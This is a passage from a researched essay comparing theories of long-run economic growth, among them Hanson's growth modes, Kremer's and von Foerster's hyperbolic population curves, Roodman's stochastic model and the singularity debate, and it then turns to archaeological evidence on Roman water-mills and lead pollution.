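$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

The power *a* describes how much the two modes replace or help each other. At *a* = 1, the formula simply adds the two. When *a* is very large, the total nearly equals the larger of the two, so growth switches to the new rate almost as soon as the new mode overtakes the old. When *a* is between 0 and 1, each mode makes the other more productive, and the change is gradual.

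| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Leads from (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Leads from (CES) | Power *a* of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 1730 | | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson's reading of the two powers is plausible. Farming mostly replaced hunting because both needed the same land and people. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming.

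The powers also determine how long each change lasted. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' own rates, with weights $x^a$ and $y^a$. The new mode's weight climbs from 10% to 90% in

$$T = \frac{\ln 81}{a\,(g_y - g_x)}$$

years, where each *g* is a mode's growth rate, or 0.69 divided by its doubling time. This gives about 2,400 years for farming and 430 for industry. Farming counts as the sharp change because 2,400 years is only about 1% of the time the hunting economy took to double. The change to industry is shorter in years, but it lasts almost half a doubling of the farming economy.

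The CES fit has an average error of 1.7%, against 1.8% for the sum. Both have eight adjustable parameters, whereas a hyperbola needs only two or three, and extra parameters nearly always improve a fit. Even so, an error six times smaller than the hyperbola's is evidence for Hanson's view. But in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that neither Hanson nor almost anyone else in this field had tested the quality of fit systematically. If a curve has the right shape, its errors should look random. Hanson's largest errors don't, because they seem to come from swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

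As a check, Hanson refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to forecast growth over the next century. World product in his series rose 37-fold. The sum of exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise, and the CES model only 22-fold, mainly because it put the change to industry around 2060. Hanson still prefers the CES model. It forecast worse and barely fits better, so his reason seems to be that its modes are easier to interpret.

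### Is industry a single mode?

The CES model removes the 58-year mode, but industry doesn't become the leading mode until 2020, so most of the twentieth century's railways, power stations and car factories fall in a period still led by "farming". Also, *x* and *y* can't be the outputs of two real sectors, because at a power of 0.094, two modes of size 100 combine to about 160,000 rather than 200.

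Hanson accepted that the labels could not be taken literally and looked for something that had been growing at the new rate before the whole economy did. He suggested science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. Perhaps the new mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, whereas the old one relied on neighbours passing seeds and tools to each other. Hanson rightly called this evidence weak. Many things grow quickly from a tiny base, so a search for something with a doubling time of 6 to 15 years was likely to succeed.

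A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, and no leading economy has kept that up. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) puts growth in US output per person at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Countries that grew much faster, such as Japan, were catching up and later slowed down.

The years since 2000 also count against the CES model. Its fitted numbers imply that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, which adds an extra factor of four to growth in output per person since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods. If that adjustment had continued at the same pace, actual growth would be about 2.3-fold, still below the model's 2.7.

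Defenders of a separate industrial mode can reply that countries industrialised at different times. Britain industrialised early, Japan several generations later and China later still, so world growth could speed up gradually even if each country changed quickly. Suppose a tenth of the world economy starts growing at 3% a year in 1800 while the rest grows at 0.1%. World growth is then 0.4% in 1800, 1.0% in 1850 and 2.0% in 1900, although neither part's growth rate has changed since 1800.

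Ben Garfinkel, who wrote *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, gives a version of this defence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had objected in the comments that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly. Garfinkel replied that industry spread too unevenly to expect a neat sum of exponentials during the transition. This accounts for the slow transition and probably for the odd date of 2020, but not for the 12% growth rate, which no country at the frontier has come close to sustaining.

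Garfinkel's own case for a step relies less on growth curves than on differences between the societies. Foragers who moved camp could not build up much capital. In farming societies, most people worked the land, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. Industrial societies differ on all these points.

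Christiano thinks a long list like this weakens the argument. If seven separate things raised growth, they should have arrived at different times and produced a smooth rise, unless something made them change together. Garfinkel offers the economic historian Robert Allen's account as a possible link. In that account, trade made English wages unusually high, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Garfinkel admits that such causal stories are never entirely satisfying. He also doubts that growth in the earlier eras was cleanly exponential, and thinks it more likely that growth in each was irregular, with a rough limit on how fast it could go.

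Roodman's more basic objection is that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the industrial economy already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and has been doubling ever since, from a start too small to notice. Even in 1500, the term that doubles every 15 years would have been about a hundred-millionth of its size in 1903. This is absurd as a history of industry, but harmless if the sum is only a way to draw a curve with bends in it. Roodman knows of no simple theory that produces growth in jumps, but he finds it quite plausible that growth did jump.

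### What archaeologists found

The case for a step looks stronger for farming than for industry. Christiano doubts the industrial step but accepts the farming one in principle. If total food is what people find plus what they produce, and only production keeps growing, then total growth should speed up once production makes up a large share of the food.

But the change from foraging to farming was slow. People in southwest Asia gathered wild cereals more than 20,000 years ago and were planting them by about 9500 BCE. The ears of wild wheat shatter when ripe and scatter their seed, while domestic wheat holds its grain until someone threshes it. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies used field experiments to estimate in 1990 that early farmers could have bred the domestic form within two centuries, and perhaps within a few decades. Plant remains suggest the process took much longer. Ken-ichi Tanno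 and George Willcox reported in 2006 that wheat with non-shattering ears emerged about 9,500 years ago, and that the shattering kind was still common in cultivated fields 2,000 years later. People in Mexico domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago, but it took another four or five thousand years to become a staple.

Many groups grew a few crops but got most of their food from the wild, sometimes for thousands of years. Others did not farm at all. Abu Hureyra, in what is now Syria, is one of the best-known early farming sites. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* points out that while its residents were growing cereals, almost everyone else was still hunting and gathering. Foraging societies survived until quite recently in large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia, and throughout Australia.

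None of this rules out Hanson's fit, because a growth mode can exist for a long time before it affects the world total. Run backwards from 4856 BCE to 9500 BCE, his farming mode halves five times, to about 3% of its later size, which seems about right for a scattering of villages. His transition formula puts the main change in world growth between roughly 6000 and 3700 BCE, several thousand years after the first planting.

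Hanson has also described the change in a way that contradicts this fit. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts that growth sped up smoothly from around 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900 on the way to industry. The two periods are comparable relative to the doubling time of the old mode. Three hundred years is a third of a farming doubling, and a third of a hunting doubling is about 75,000 years. In the CES fit, however, farming arrived far more sharply than industry, in about 2,400 years.

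To support the smooth version, Hanson cites a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan, full of artefacts typical of much later sites, and evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. These finds are good evidence that behaviour changed gradually, but much weaker evidence about population growth, which the model describes.

### More people or more capable people?

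Hanson uses population to measure human ability for most of history, and population did rise enormously. In *WEEK 2*, his notes for a graduate course, DeLong (2026) describes growth from 10,000 foragers to 200 million farmers. He also writes that the people who took up farming became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal".

Skeletal evidence mostly supports him. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around 1200 CE, the later skeletons have many more signs of anaemia, infection and poor childhood nutrition. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of ancient Europeans with the heights their genes predicted. Relative to those predictions, early farmers were nearly four centimetres shorter than earlier people.

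Lesions on bones are an imperfect measure of health, because a disease marks the bones only if the person lives long enough for the damage to form. A skeleton with lesions may have belonged to someone tougher than a neighbour who died quickly and left clean bones. Height is less open to this problem, and Equitable Growth reports no consistent trend in heights between the invention of agriculture and the coming of industry. The benefits were also shared unequally, with upper-class children growing four to six inches taller than working-class children. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history.

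A sicker population can still grow faster, because the growth rates are tiny. At a doubling time of 909 years, each generation is about 2% larger than the last, so 200 parents raise 204 children to adulthood, compared with almost exactly 200 among foragers. Settled mothers did not have to carry infants from camp to camp and could wean them earlier onto porridge, so they probably had children closer together. The extra births would have been enough to outweigh many extra deaths.

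A jump in population growth is therefore poor evidence that individuals had become more capable, though it is better evidence that societies had. Stored grain and dense settlement eventually supported smiths, scribes and standing armies, which no foraging band could have maintained, but most of these appeared thousands of years after farming began. If the early figures are roughly right, farming passes the growth test, but it fails the agent test for the same reason industry does.

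### A fourth mode?

Hanson asked what would happen if the series continued. To get more jumps, he added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, in which the largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years. The doubling time then shortened by a factor of about 150 with hunting, 250 with farming and 145 with industry. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

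The three answers agree closely, partly because of the choice of the CES model. In the sum of four exponentials, the last two jumps are by factors of only about 15 and 4, so the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. Also, if the hunting mode began 200,000 years ago instead of two million, with the same 10,000 people, its doubling time would be about a tenth as long, and the jump to farming would be closer to 25-fold than 250-fold.

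Later versions also vary. In another abstract of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he suggested that machine intelligence at or above the human level could cause the change. In a passage from the article quoted by Econlib (2008), he forecast that growth would speed up 60 to 250 times, so that an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. But 15 years divided by those factors is three weeks to three months. Getting a week to a month requires starting from the CES model's six-year doubling time, which the world economy has never reached.

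Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would start by counting doublings of output instead of years. This makes sense if a new mode needs an economy of a certain size or density before it can start, which is the simplest explanation he offers for why faster growth didn't begin earlier. In the CES model, world product doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. If industry had lasted for either number of doublings, the next mode would have arrived in 1996 or 1976. Both dates had already passed without a new mode when Hanson published them. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode arrives in 2072. When he instead counted the doublings of each mode's own term, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120. The sum of exponentials gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

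With so few cases, one should expect dates spread over two centuries. By 2000, world product had doubled about 26 times across the three modes, with two changes of mode. If the chance of a change is the same in every doubling, the best estimate is about 8% per doubling. That gives roughly a one in three chance of a change over the next five doublings, which would take about a century at recent growth rates. But because there have been only two changes, a standard 95% confidence range for that chance runs from about 5% to 75%.

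Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, makes the same complaint about a similar forecast. He argues that calling two events "phase shifts" implies a law that nobody has shown to exist. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can simply assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. That is true, but it supports keeping an open mind more than it supports expecting a doubling time of two weeks. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* takes a position between theirs, finding no strong reason to think that growth modes follow a pattern but treating Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

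If a fourth mode comes, the growth figures would give very little warning. Hanson worked through an example with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks. In 2040, the new mode raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value, which no statistician could detect. In 2041 the increase is 6%, about the difference between growth of 3.5% and 3.7%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years.

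## The view that history follows one accelerating curve

Hanson explains each jump in growth with a new growth mode. A simpler theory uses a single process that has run since prehistory, in which people have ideas, ideas support more people, and a larger population has more ideas. Growth of this kind would look like stagnation for thousands of years and then speed up within a few generations. If the theory is right, the Industrial Revolution does not need a special cause in eighteenth-century England, because it is the period when an existing growth curve became steep.

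### How people and ideas feed each other

The economist Michael Kremer set out the argument step by step. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts with an economy in which output *Y* depends on technology *A* and population *p*, while the amount of land stays fixed:

$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is therefore $A\,p^{\alpha-1}$, which rises with technology $A$ and falls with population $p$.

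Kremer then assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population grows when income is above some subsistence level $\bar{y}$ and shrinks when income is below it. Population settles where income equals $\bar{y}$:

$$p = (A/\bar{y})^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Kremer's generous estimate of land's share of income (1 − α) is about one-third. At that value, an invention that raises output by 1% ends up supporting about 3% more people, with no rise in income per person.

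The remaining assumption concerns ideas. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs no more to make if a million people use it than if ten do. Twice as many people therefore raise technology twice as fast, so its growth rate is *gp*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Combining this with the equation for population gives

$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

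The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which is hyperbolic growth with *b* = 1.

The fact that populous countries are often poor does not contradict this view, because *p* is the number of people who can learn from each other, even after a long delay, not the population of one country. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use inventions from at least as many people.

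The theory also holds if ideas get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, it counts for less and less as technology advances. In Kremer's model, this lowers *b* from 1 to about two-thirds, which is still above zero, so growth still leads to infinity. But the theory does require better technology to lead to more people.

There is good evidence for that link before industrialization. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries with more and less productive land and technology. Up to 1500, the more productive countries had denser populations but not significantly higher incomes. The historian Bret Devereaux warns against taking this too far in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*. He thinks ordinary people had better living conditions under the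 Roman Empire, and worse ones in Sparta, than a strict Malthusian would expect. A few good centuries hardly affect a curve that covers ten thousand years, but they matter a lot when dating a break to within a century.

### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, had reached the same curve 33 years earlier with a different argument. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts with fruit flies in a milk bottle, where each extra fly makes life harder for the others, so growth slows as the bottle fills. But people can communicate and form coalitions, until in the extreme case all of humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature. If larger coalitions play better, population growth should speed up as the population rises.

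To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve by least squares:

$$N = \frac{179\ \text{billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here *t* is the year. The typical error was about 7% over two thousand years, a period that included several technological revolutions. Von Foerster and colleagues concluded that people had always found the technology to feed themselves and would continue to. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

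The formula gives absurd results for the distant past as well as for the future. It implies that about 200,000 people lived a million years ago, which is not unreasonable, but also that a lone first human lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed this out themselves.

The exact date was partly a joke. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gives an error of five and a half years either way. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, so von Foerster only had to choose among a few days, and the 13th is a Friday in 2026.

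Some people did not realize that von Foerster's doomsday prediction was a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced him as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says von Foerster wanted to show that one cannot simply project a self-regulating system's past into the future. He also wanted people to act before the planet's limits forced them to.

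The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The table compares the formula with what happened. The table's growth rates come from the formula, which implies growth of 0.99/(2026.87 − *t*) a year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth in formula | Actual growth |
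|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby pointed this out in Science in 1987, in a piece listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* as "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". It was still true at the halfway point in 1994, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the formula stopped being accurate around 1993.

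This record makes the formula look more accurate than it was. By 1980 the formula implied population growth of 2.1% a year and rising, while actual growth was 1.8% and falling. The total stayed close for another decade or so only because unusually fast growth in the 1950s and 1960s had put the world ahead of the formula. The failure was visible in the growth rate by the late 1970s, and the gap then widened quickly. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

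### Kremer's million years and five landmasses

Kremer extended the test back a million years. His figures fit the theory well for recent centuries. Between 1500 and 1960, world population rose about sevenfold, from 425 million to 3.02 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about eightfold, from 0.25% to 2.0%.

The fit is much looser before that. Between 1000 and 500 BCE, the world had 50 to 100 million people and grew by 0.14% a year. In the first two centuries CE it had at least 170 million, so the theory predicts faster growth, but the population grew less than half as fast. Kremer's table also shows no growth at all from 200 to 400, from 1200 to 1300 and from 1600 to 1650. If accidents of war, disease and climate can hold growth down for a century or two, the recovery that follows can be mistaken for a new era.

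A rising curve for the whole world can't show that more people produce more ideas, because almost everything else rose too. Kremer therefore also compared places that had no contact with each other, which Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* calls a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, the sea separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. If these places started with similar technology, the larger ones should have progressed faster because they had more people.

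By 1500 the Old World had about five people per square kilometre, along with iron, writing and gunpowder. The Americas had about a third of a person per square kilometre, with cities and farms but no iron tools. Australia had about one person for every forty square kilometres, and everyone there lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania's few thousand people lacked several tools that mainland Australians used, including boomerangs and spear-throwers. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

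Kremer's theory predicts exactly this technological ranking. But five cases are few, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as more species of plants and animals to domesticate. Tasmania and mainland Australia are the best pair to compare because their wildlife was similar. Their technology fits the theory better than their population does, since estimates for Tasmania are so uncertain that it may have been as densely settled as the mainland. The comparison is decent evidence that small, isolated groups invent fewer technologies and lose more of the ones they have. It can't show how strongly population feeds back into growth, and the shape of the curve depends on that.

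### Does the Industrial Revolution lie on the curve?

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, makes the strongest claim for a single curve. Using estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, he plotted one divided by world output, as Yakovenko later did with population. The points from 1000 to 1955 lay close to one straight line. Nielsen concluded that there was no takeoff "at *any time*" in those centuries and that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth.

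Nielsen's plot of reciprocals is badly suited to finding a takeoff. Taking reciprocals spreads small values apart and squeezes large ones together, so errors in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries are almost invisible. For 1913, Nielsen's line gives world output of about $2.0 trillion in 1990 dollars, while Maddison's estimate is about $2.7 trillion. Maddison's figure is more than a third higher, but the gap on the chart is less than 1% of the line's height in year 1. Between 1870 and 1913, output grew about 2.5-fold in Maddison's data and only 1.7-fold on Nielsen's curve. Nielsen himself reports as exceptions that output in year 1 is 77% off the line and that Africa switched around 1820 to a hyperbola about four times as fast, which he attributes to colonisation.

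Roodman's test is fairer because it uses only earlier data to assess each figure. If his model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, so three high ones in a row, for 1820, 1870 and 1913, are hard to attribute to chance. The four figures since 1990 had low percentiles. The model's predictions were therefore too low for nineteenth-century growth and too high for growth in recent decades.

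The model supports a weaker version of the one-curve view. Roodman included random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, that affect everything after them, and ran 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. The median history reached infinity in 1527, but the dates varied enormously. In a smaller set of twenty, one took off by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE. If the model is roughly right, something like an industrial revolution was almost bound to happen eventually, but it did not have to happen in the eighteenth century.

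When he started the simulations from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Growth has not followed that path so far. A smooth curve with his value of *b* that reaches infinity in 2047 implies world economic growth of nearly 9% in 2026, about three times the recent rate.

Two papers from 2025 looked for breaks in the population data instead. Yakovenko fitted separate curves to the periods before and after the kink at about 1693. If the earlier curve had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the actual number. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, used a different method on 206 data points, which they had to derive by smoothing scattered estimates. They found that growth was hyperbolic from around 1680 until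 about 1966, and that for twelve thousand years before that it alternated between exponential stretches and faster bursts. The early bursts may not be real, because of the smoothing. The switch in the late seventeenth century is more believable, because it appears in both papers.

The kink is evidence against one smooth curve, but the two papers are much less convincing when they link it to the Industrial Revolution. In 1700 steam engines had barely begun to pump water out of mines. More than half of the people added to the world in the following century lived in China, which did not industrialise until much later. New crops from the Americas, such as maize and sweet potatoes, and recovery from the wars that accompanied the fall of the Ming dynasty are likelier causes.

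Different fits also give very different dates for the mathematical singularity:

| Source | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 1–1958 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
| Nielsen | World output, 1000–1955 | 1972 |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BCE–2019 | 2047 ± 16 |
| Yakovenko | Population before 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko | Population since 1700 | 2030 |
| Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues | Population, 1680–1966 | 2026 |

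Yakovenko's data up to 1700 point to doomsday in 3130, 1,100 years later than his data since then. This conflicts with the claim by von Foerster and colleagues that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. Their claim would mean that the modern world was already implicit in the medieval one.

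Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, give another reason not to take any single date too seriously. They estimated that the curves for population and world output would both reach infinity in 2052, plus or minus ten years. But when they fixed the date in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050, each choice fitted the population data reasonably well, and when they fitted a simple curve without fixing the date, the result was 2078. Like Sandberg and Ord, they took the infinite date as a sign of a change in how the system behaves, and they thought that change had probably already begun.

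Specific causes can still matter even if growth follows one accelerating curve. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) models the same loop between people and ideas, and reproduces thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a sudden rise. But the model matches the timing only if people get better at rewarding inventors, for instance through property rights. In the simulations, this was arguably the most important single factor in the change to modern growth. So the loop may explain why growth sped up over ten thousand years, while the date of the takeoff depended on laws and institutions.

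### Why the curve failed

In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, better food, sanitation and medicine cut death rates, first in rich countries and then almost everywhere. Birth rates stayed high for a while, so population surged. Then parents began to have fewer children, as more children survived, schooling became more important, women had more paid work and contraception became easier to get. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. Worldwide, the average woman had about five children in the early 1960s and has a little over two today.

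The formula would have failed soon even without this change. The growth rate it predicts passed 4% a year in 2002, and hardly any population has grown faster than that for long without immigration, because pregnancy and childhood take time.

Kremer's fuller model allows for both facts. If population can't keep up with technology, income rises above subsistence. If richer people then choose smaller families, population growth eventually falls, as it has. This is a sensible revision, but Kremer made it in 1993, about 25 years after population growth had peaked, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

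Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. That is true of the formula, but in the paper von Foerster and colleagues did discuss a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. They calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just over two children, which they thought would be extraordinarily hard to achieve. Shendruk notes that the birth rate has roughly halved since 1960. Some governments pushed hard for this, above all China's, but most of the change came from parents' own decisions.

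Since the 1970s, the world has added each billion people in 11 to 13 years, so growth has been roughly linear. The formula that Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues fitted to the years since 1966 is also very nearly a straight line. Yakovenko instead expects the population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. He gets this fall because he chose a formula that is symmetrical around 2030, so the decline mirrors the rise. The latest count of 8.3 billion is already above his peak, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations'.

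The failed forecast shows that a good fit to the past is not enough to justify extending a curve. It also refutes the theory's assumption that people will always turn higher output into more children, but not the claim that more people produce more ideas. The surprises in Roodman's test and the kink near 1700 are stronger evidence about whether growth before 1960 followed a single hyperbola than anything that happened in November 2026.

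### The cancelled singularity

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019, based partly on conversations with Paul Christiano, that the singularity had been cancelled. He plotted how long the world economy took to double and found that the time had shrunk for thousands of years, on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but stopped shrinking around 1960. He blamed the end of accelerating population growth. In farming societies, more wealth meant more food, more people and therefore more inventors. Industrial societies instead turn wealth into machines such as tractors, which can do the work of many people but can't invent anything.

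The bend in his graph depends partly on how he drew it. He measured time backwards from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads the most recent decades across a large part of the chart. When one reader moved the reference year to 2100, a straight line passed close to all the points. But population and output growth have slowed, regardless of how one draws the graph.

His explanation fits Kremer's equations and leads to a gloomier forecast than he gave. If each idea adds a fixed amount to technology, technology can keep growing by 1% a year only if the number of researchers also grows by 1% a year. For a while, countries can manage this by moving a larger share of their people into research. But if all researchers are human, growth fades towards zero once that share stops rising and population levels off, even though the same theory once predicted infinite growth.

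Alexander saw AI as one way to restart the old loop. If AI systems can do research, money can buy more researchers again, and their research can produce the money for still more. This could work even if the systems were not much cleverer than people, as long as they were cheap enough to multiply. Parents' decisions about how many children to have, which broke the loop last time, would no longer matter, although another shortage, such as energy or materials, could break it again.

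William Nordhaus, the economist who worked out the price of light, looked for signs of such a restart in a 2015 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. He reasoned that growth could explode if computers and other capital became good enough substitutes for workers. Output would then depend less and less on the supply of labour, and people could reinvest it in more capital. Well before the explosion, capital's share of income should rise, and capital per unit of output, productivity and wages should all grow faster. Most of his tests were negative, and even the trends in the predicted direction would have taken roughly a century to reach a singularity.

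His data predate the recent advances in AI, but the productivity test still has much the same result with newer figures. American productivity growth since 2019 is barely above its long-run average. This is good evidence that an explosion has not begun, but weaker evidence that none is close, because one might begin with as little warning in the figures as in Hanson's example of a fourth mode.

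## The view that change accumulates gradually: technology from antiquity to 1750

Growth curves don't show where new techniques came from or how long people took to adopt them. Historians who trace individual techniques often find that the famous leaps were smaller than they first appeared. The "new" machine had usually existed for centuries, in another country or on a small scale, and people kept using the old machine long after the new one arrived. These historians see the Industrial Revolution as the result of a long accumulation, and they attribute some of its apparent suddenness to careless dating.

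### Finley's case for a stagnant ancient world

The view that technology advanced gradually from antiquity is hard to reconcile with an older belief that the Greeks and Romans barely improved their tools. Moses Finley, a historian of antiquity, wrote the standard statement of the older belief in a 1965 article. He listed the techniques the two civilisations had added, including the gear, the screw, the water-mill, glass-blowing and concrete, and thought they did not amount to much for fifteen hundred years.

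Finley attributed the slow technical progress of antiquity to the attitudes of the rich rather than to a lack of skill or capital, as Jon Elster explained in a 1982 review for the London Review of Books. Wealthy men wanted land and standing, and they left slaves and former slaves to run many large enterprises. In *The Ancient Economy*, Finley (1973) warned against assuming that people have always aimed at technical progress, growth or even efficiency. He liked a Roman story about a man who showed the emperor Tiberius a kind of unbreakable glass and was beheaded for it. Finley was struck that the inventor had gone to an emperor for a reward instead of to an investor for capital.

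Finley also argued from population. In a passage that the blog post *Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (2015) reproduces, he wrote that overpopulated ancient states could only send people away or bring in booty and tribute. He took this as proof that they could not raise productivity significantly. It is weaker evidence if Kremer is right that better techniques mostly led to more people before industrialization, because an ancient state could then have kept improving its farming and still faced the same pressure a century later.

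Elster pointed out that Finley contradicted himself about the water-mill. In a 1981 essay, Finley asked what scope the Greeks had for technical growth before anyone invented machines that ran on something other than muscle. In the next sentence he mentioned the water-mill, which is such a machine, and added that it was little used. Finley's case therefore depended heavily on whether people in antiquity had neglected it.

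### Mills, mines and lead

Wilson's *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world* describes how the Swedish scholar Örjan Wikander in 1984 overturned the accepted view that water-mills became common only in the early Middle Ages. Historians had believed this because written references to water-mills multiply in the fourth and fifth centuries. Wikander pointed out that new kinds of writing appeared at the same time. Law codes, saints' lives and monastery charters have reasons to mention a mill, whereas epics and tragedies do not. Most of the physical remains then known came from the second and third centuries, a period from which no surviving text mentions water-mills.

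Over the next two decades, the number of excavated sites tripled and the Roman peak became sharper. Wilson considered whether the peak might only reflect which mills happened to survive. Stone mills last better than wooden ones, but many Roman mills in northern Europe were wooden too. Rivers that change course destroy mills, and Roman mills have been exposed to this for longer than later ones. So the peak is probably real, and if anything the excavated sites understate it.

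Wilson's *Machines, power and the ancient economy* (2002) adds water-lifting devices and mining. By the first century CE the Romans were using water power widely and for several purposes. In Spain, for instance, engineers stored water above a hillside and released it in a rush to strip the soil from gold-bearing ground. The archaeologist Kevin Greene reassessed Finley's whole thesis in *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world* (2000). He thought Finley had relied too much on ancient authors and too little on the tools and workshops archaeologists had dug up.

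Greenland ice provides a check that does not depend on which texts or buildings survived. The Romans got much of their silver by smelting lead ores at about 1,200°C. Some of the lead escaped in the smoke, drifted north and fell with the snow. In *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018) measured the lead in the ice about twelve times for each year of the Roman era and dated the layers to within a year or two. Earlier researchers had only 18 samples for 1100 BCE to 800 CE, and some concluded from them that the Roman economy did not grow under the emperors.

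The finer record reverses that conclusion. Lead emissions rose quickly from 17 BCE and stayed high until the 160s CE, at nearly four times their level in the last decades of the Republic. They fell when the Antonine plague struck and did not recover until about 750.

McConnell and colleagues take the rise as a sign of substantial economic growth, but a fourfold rise in smelting does not mean a fourfold rise in economic output. The rise started from a low caused by civil war. Many of the new mines were also in northern Spain and Germany, and their smoke was two to five times as likely to reach Greenland as smoke from the old mines in southern Spain. The fall is harder to dismiss, because it lasted more than five centuries and the silver content of Roman coins fell as well.

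The evidence from mills and lead refutes the idea that people in antiquity barely used machines. But it fits poorly with a smooth rise, because both increased for two or three centuries and then declined.

### Hero's steam ball and the Antikythera mechanism

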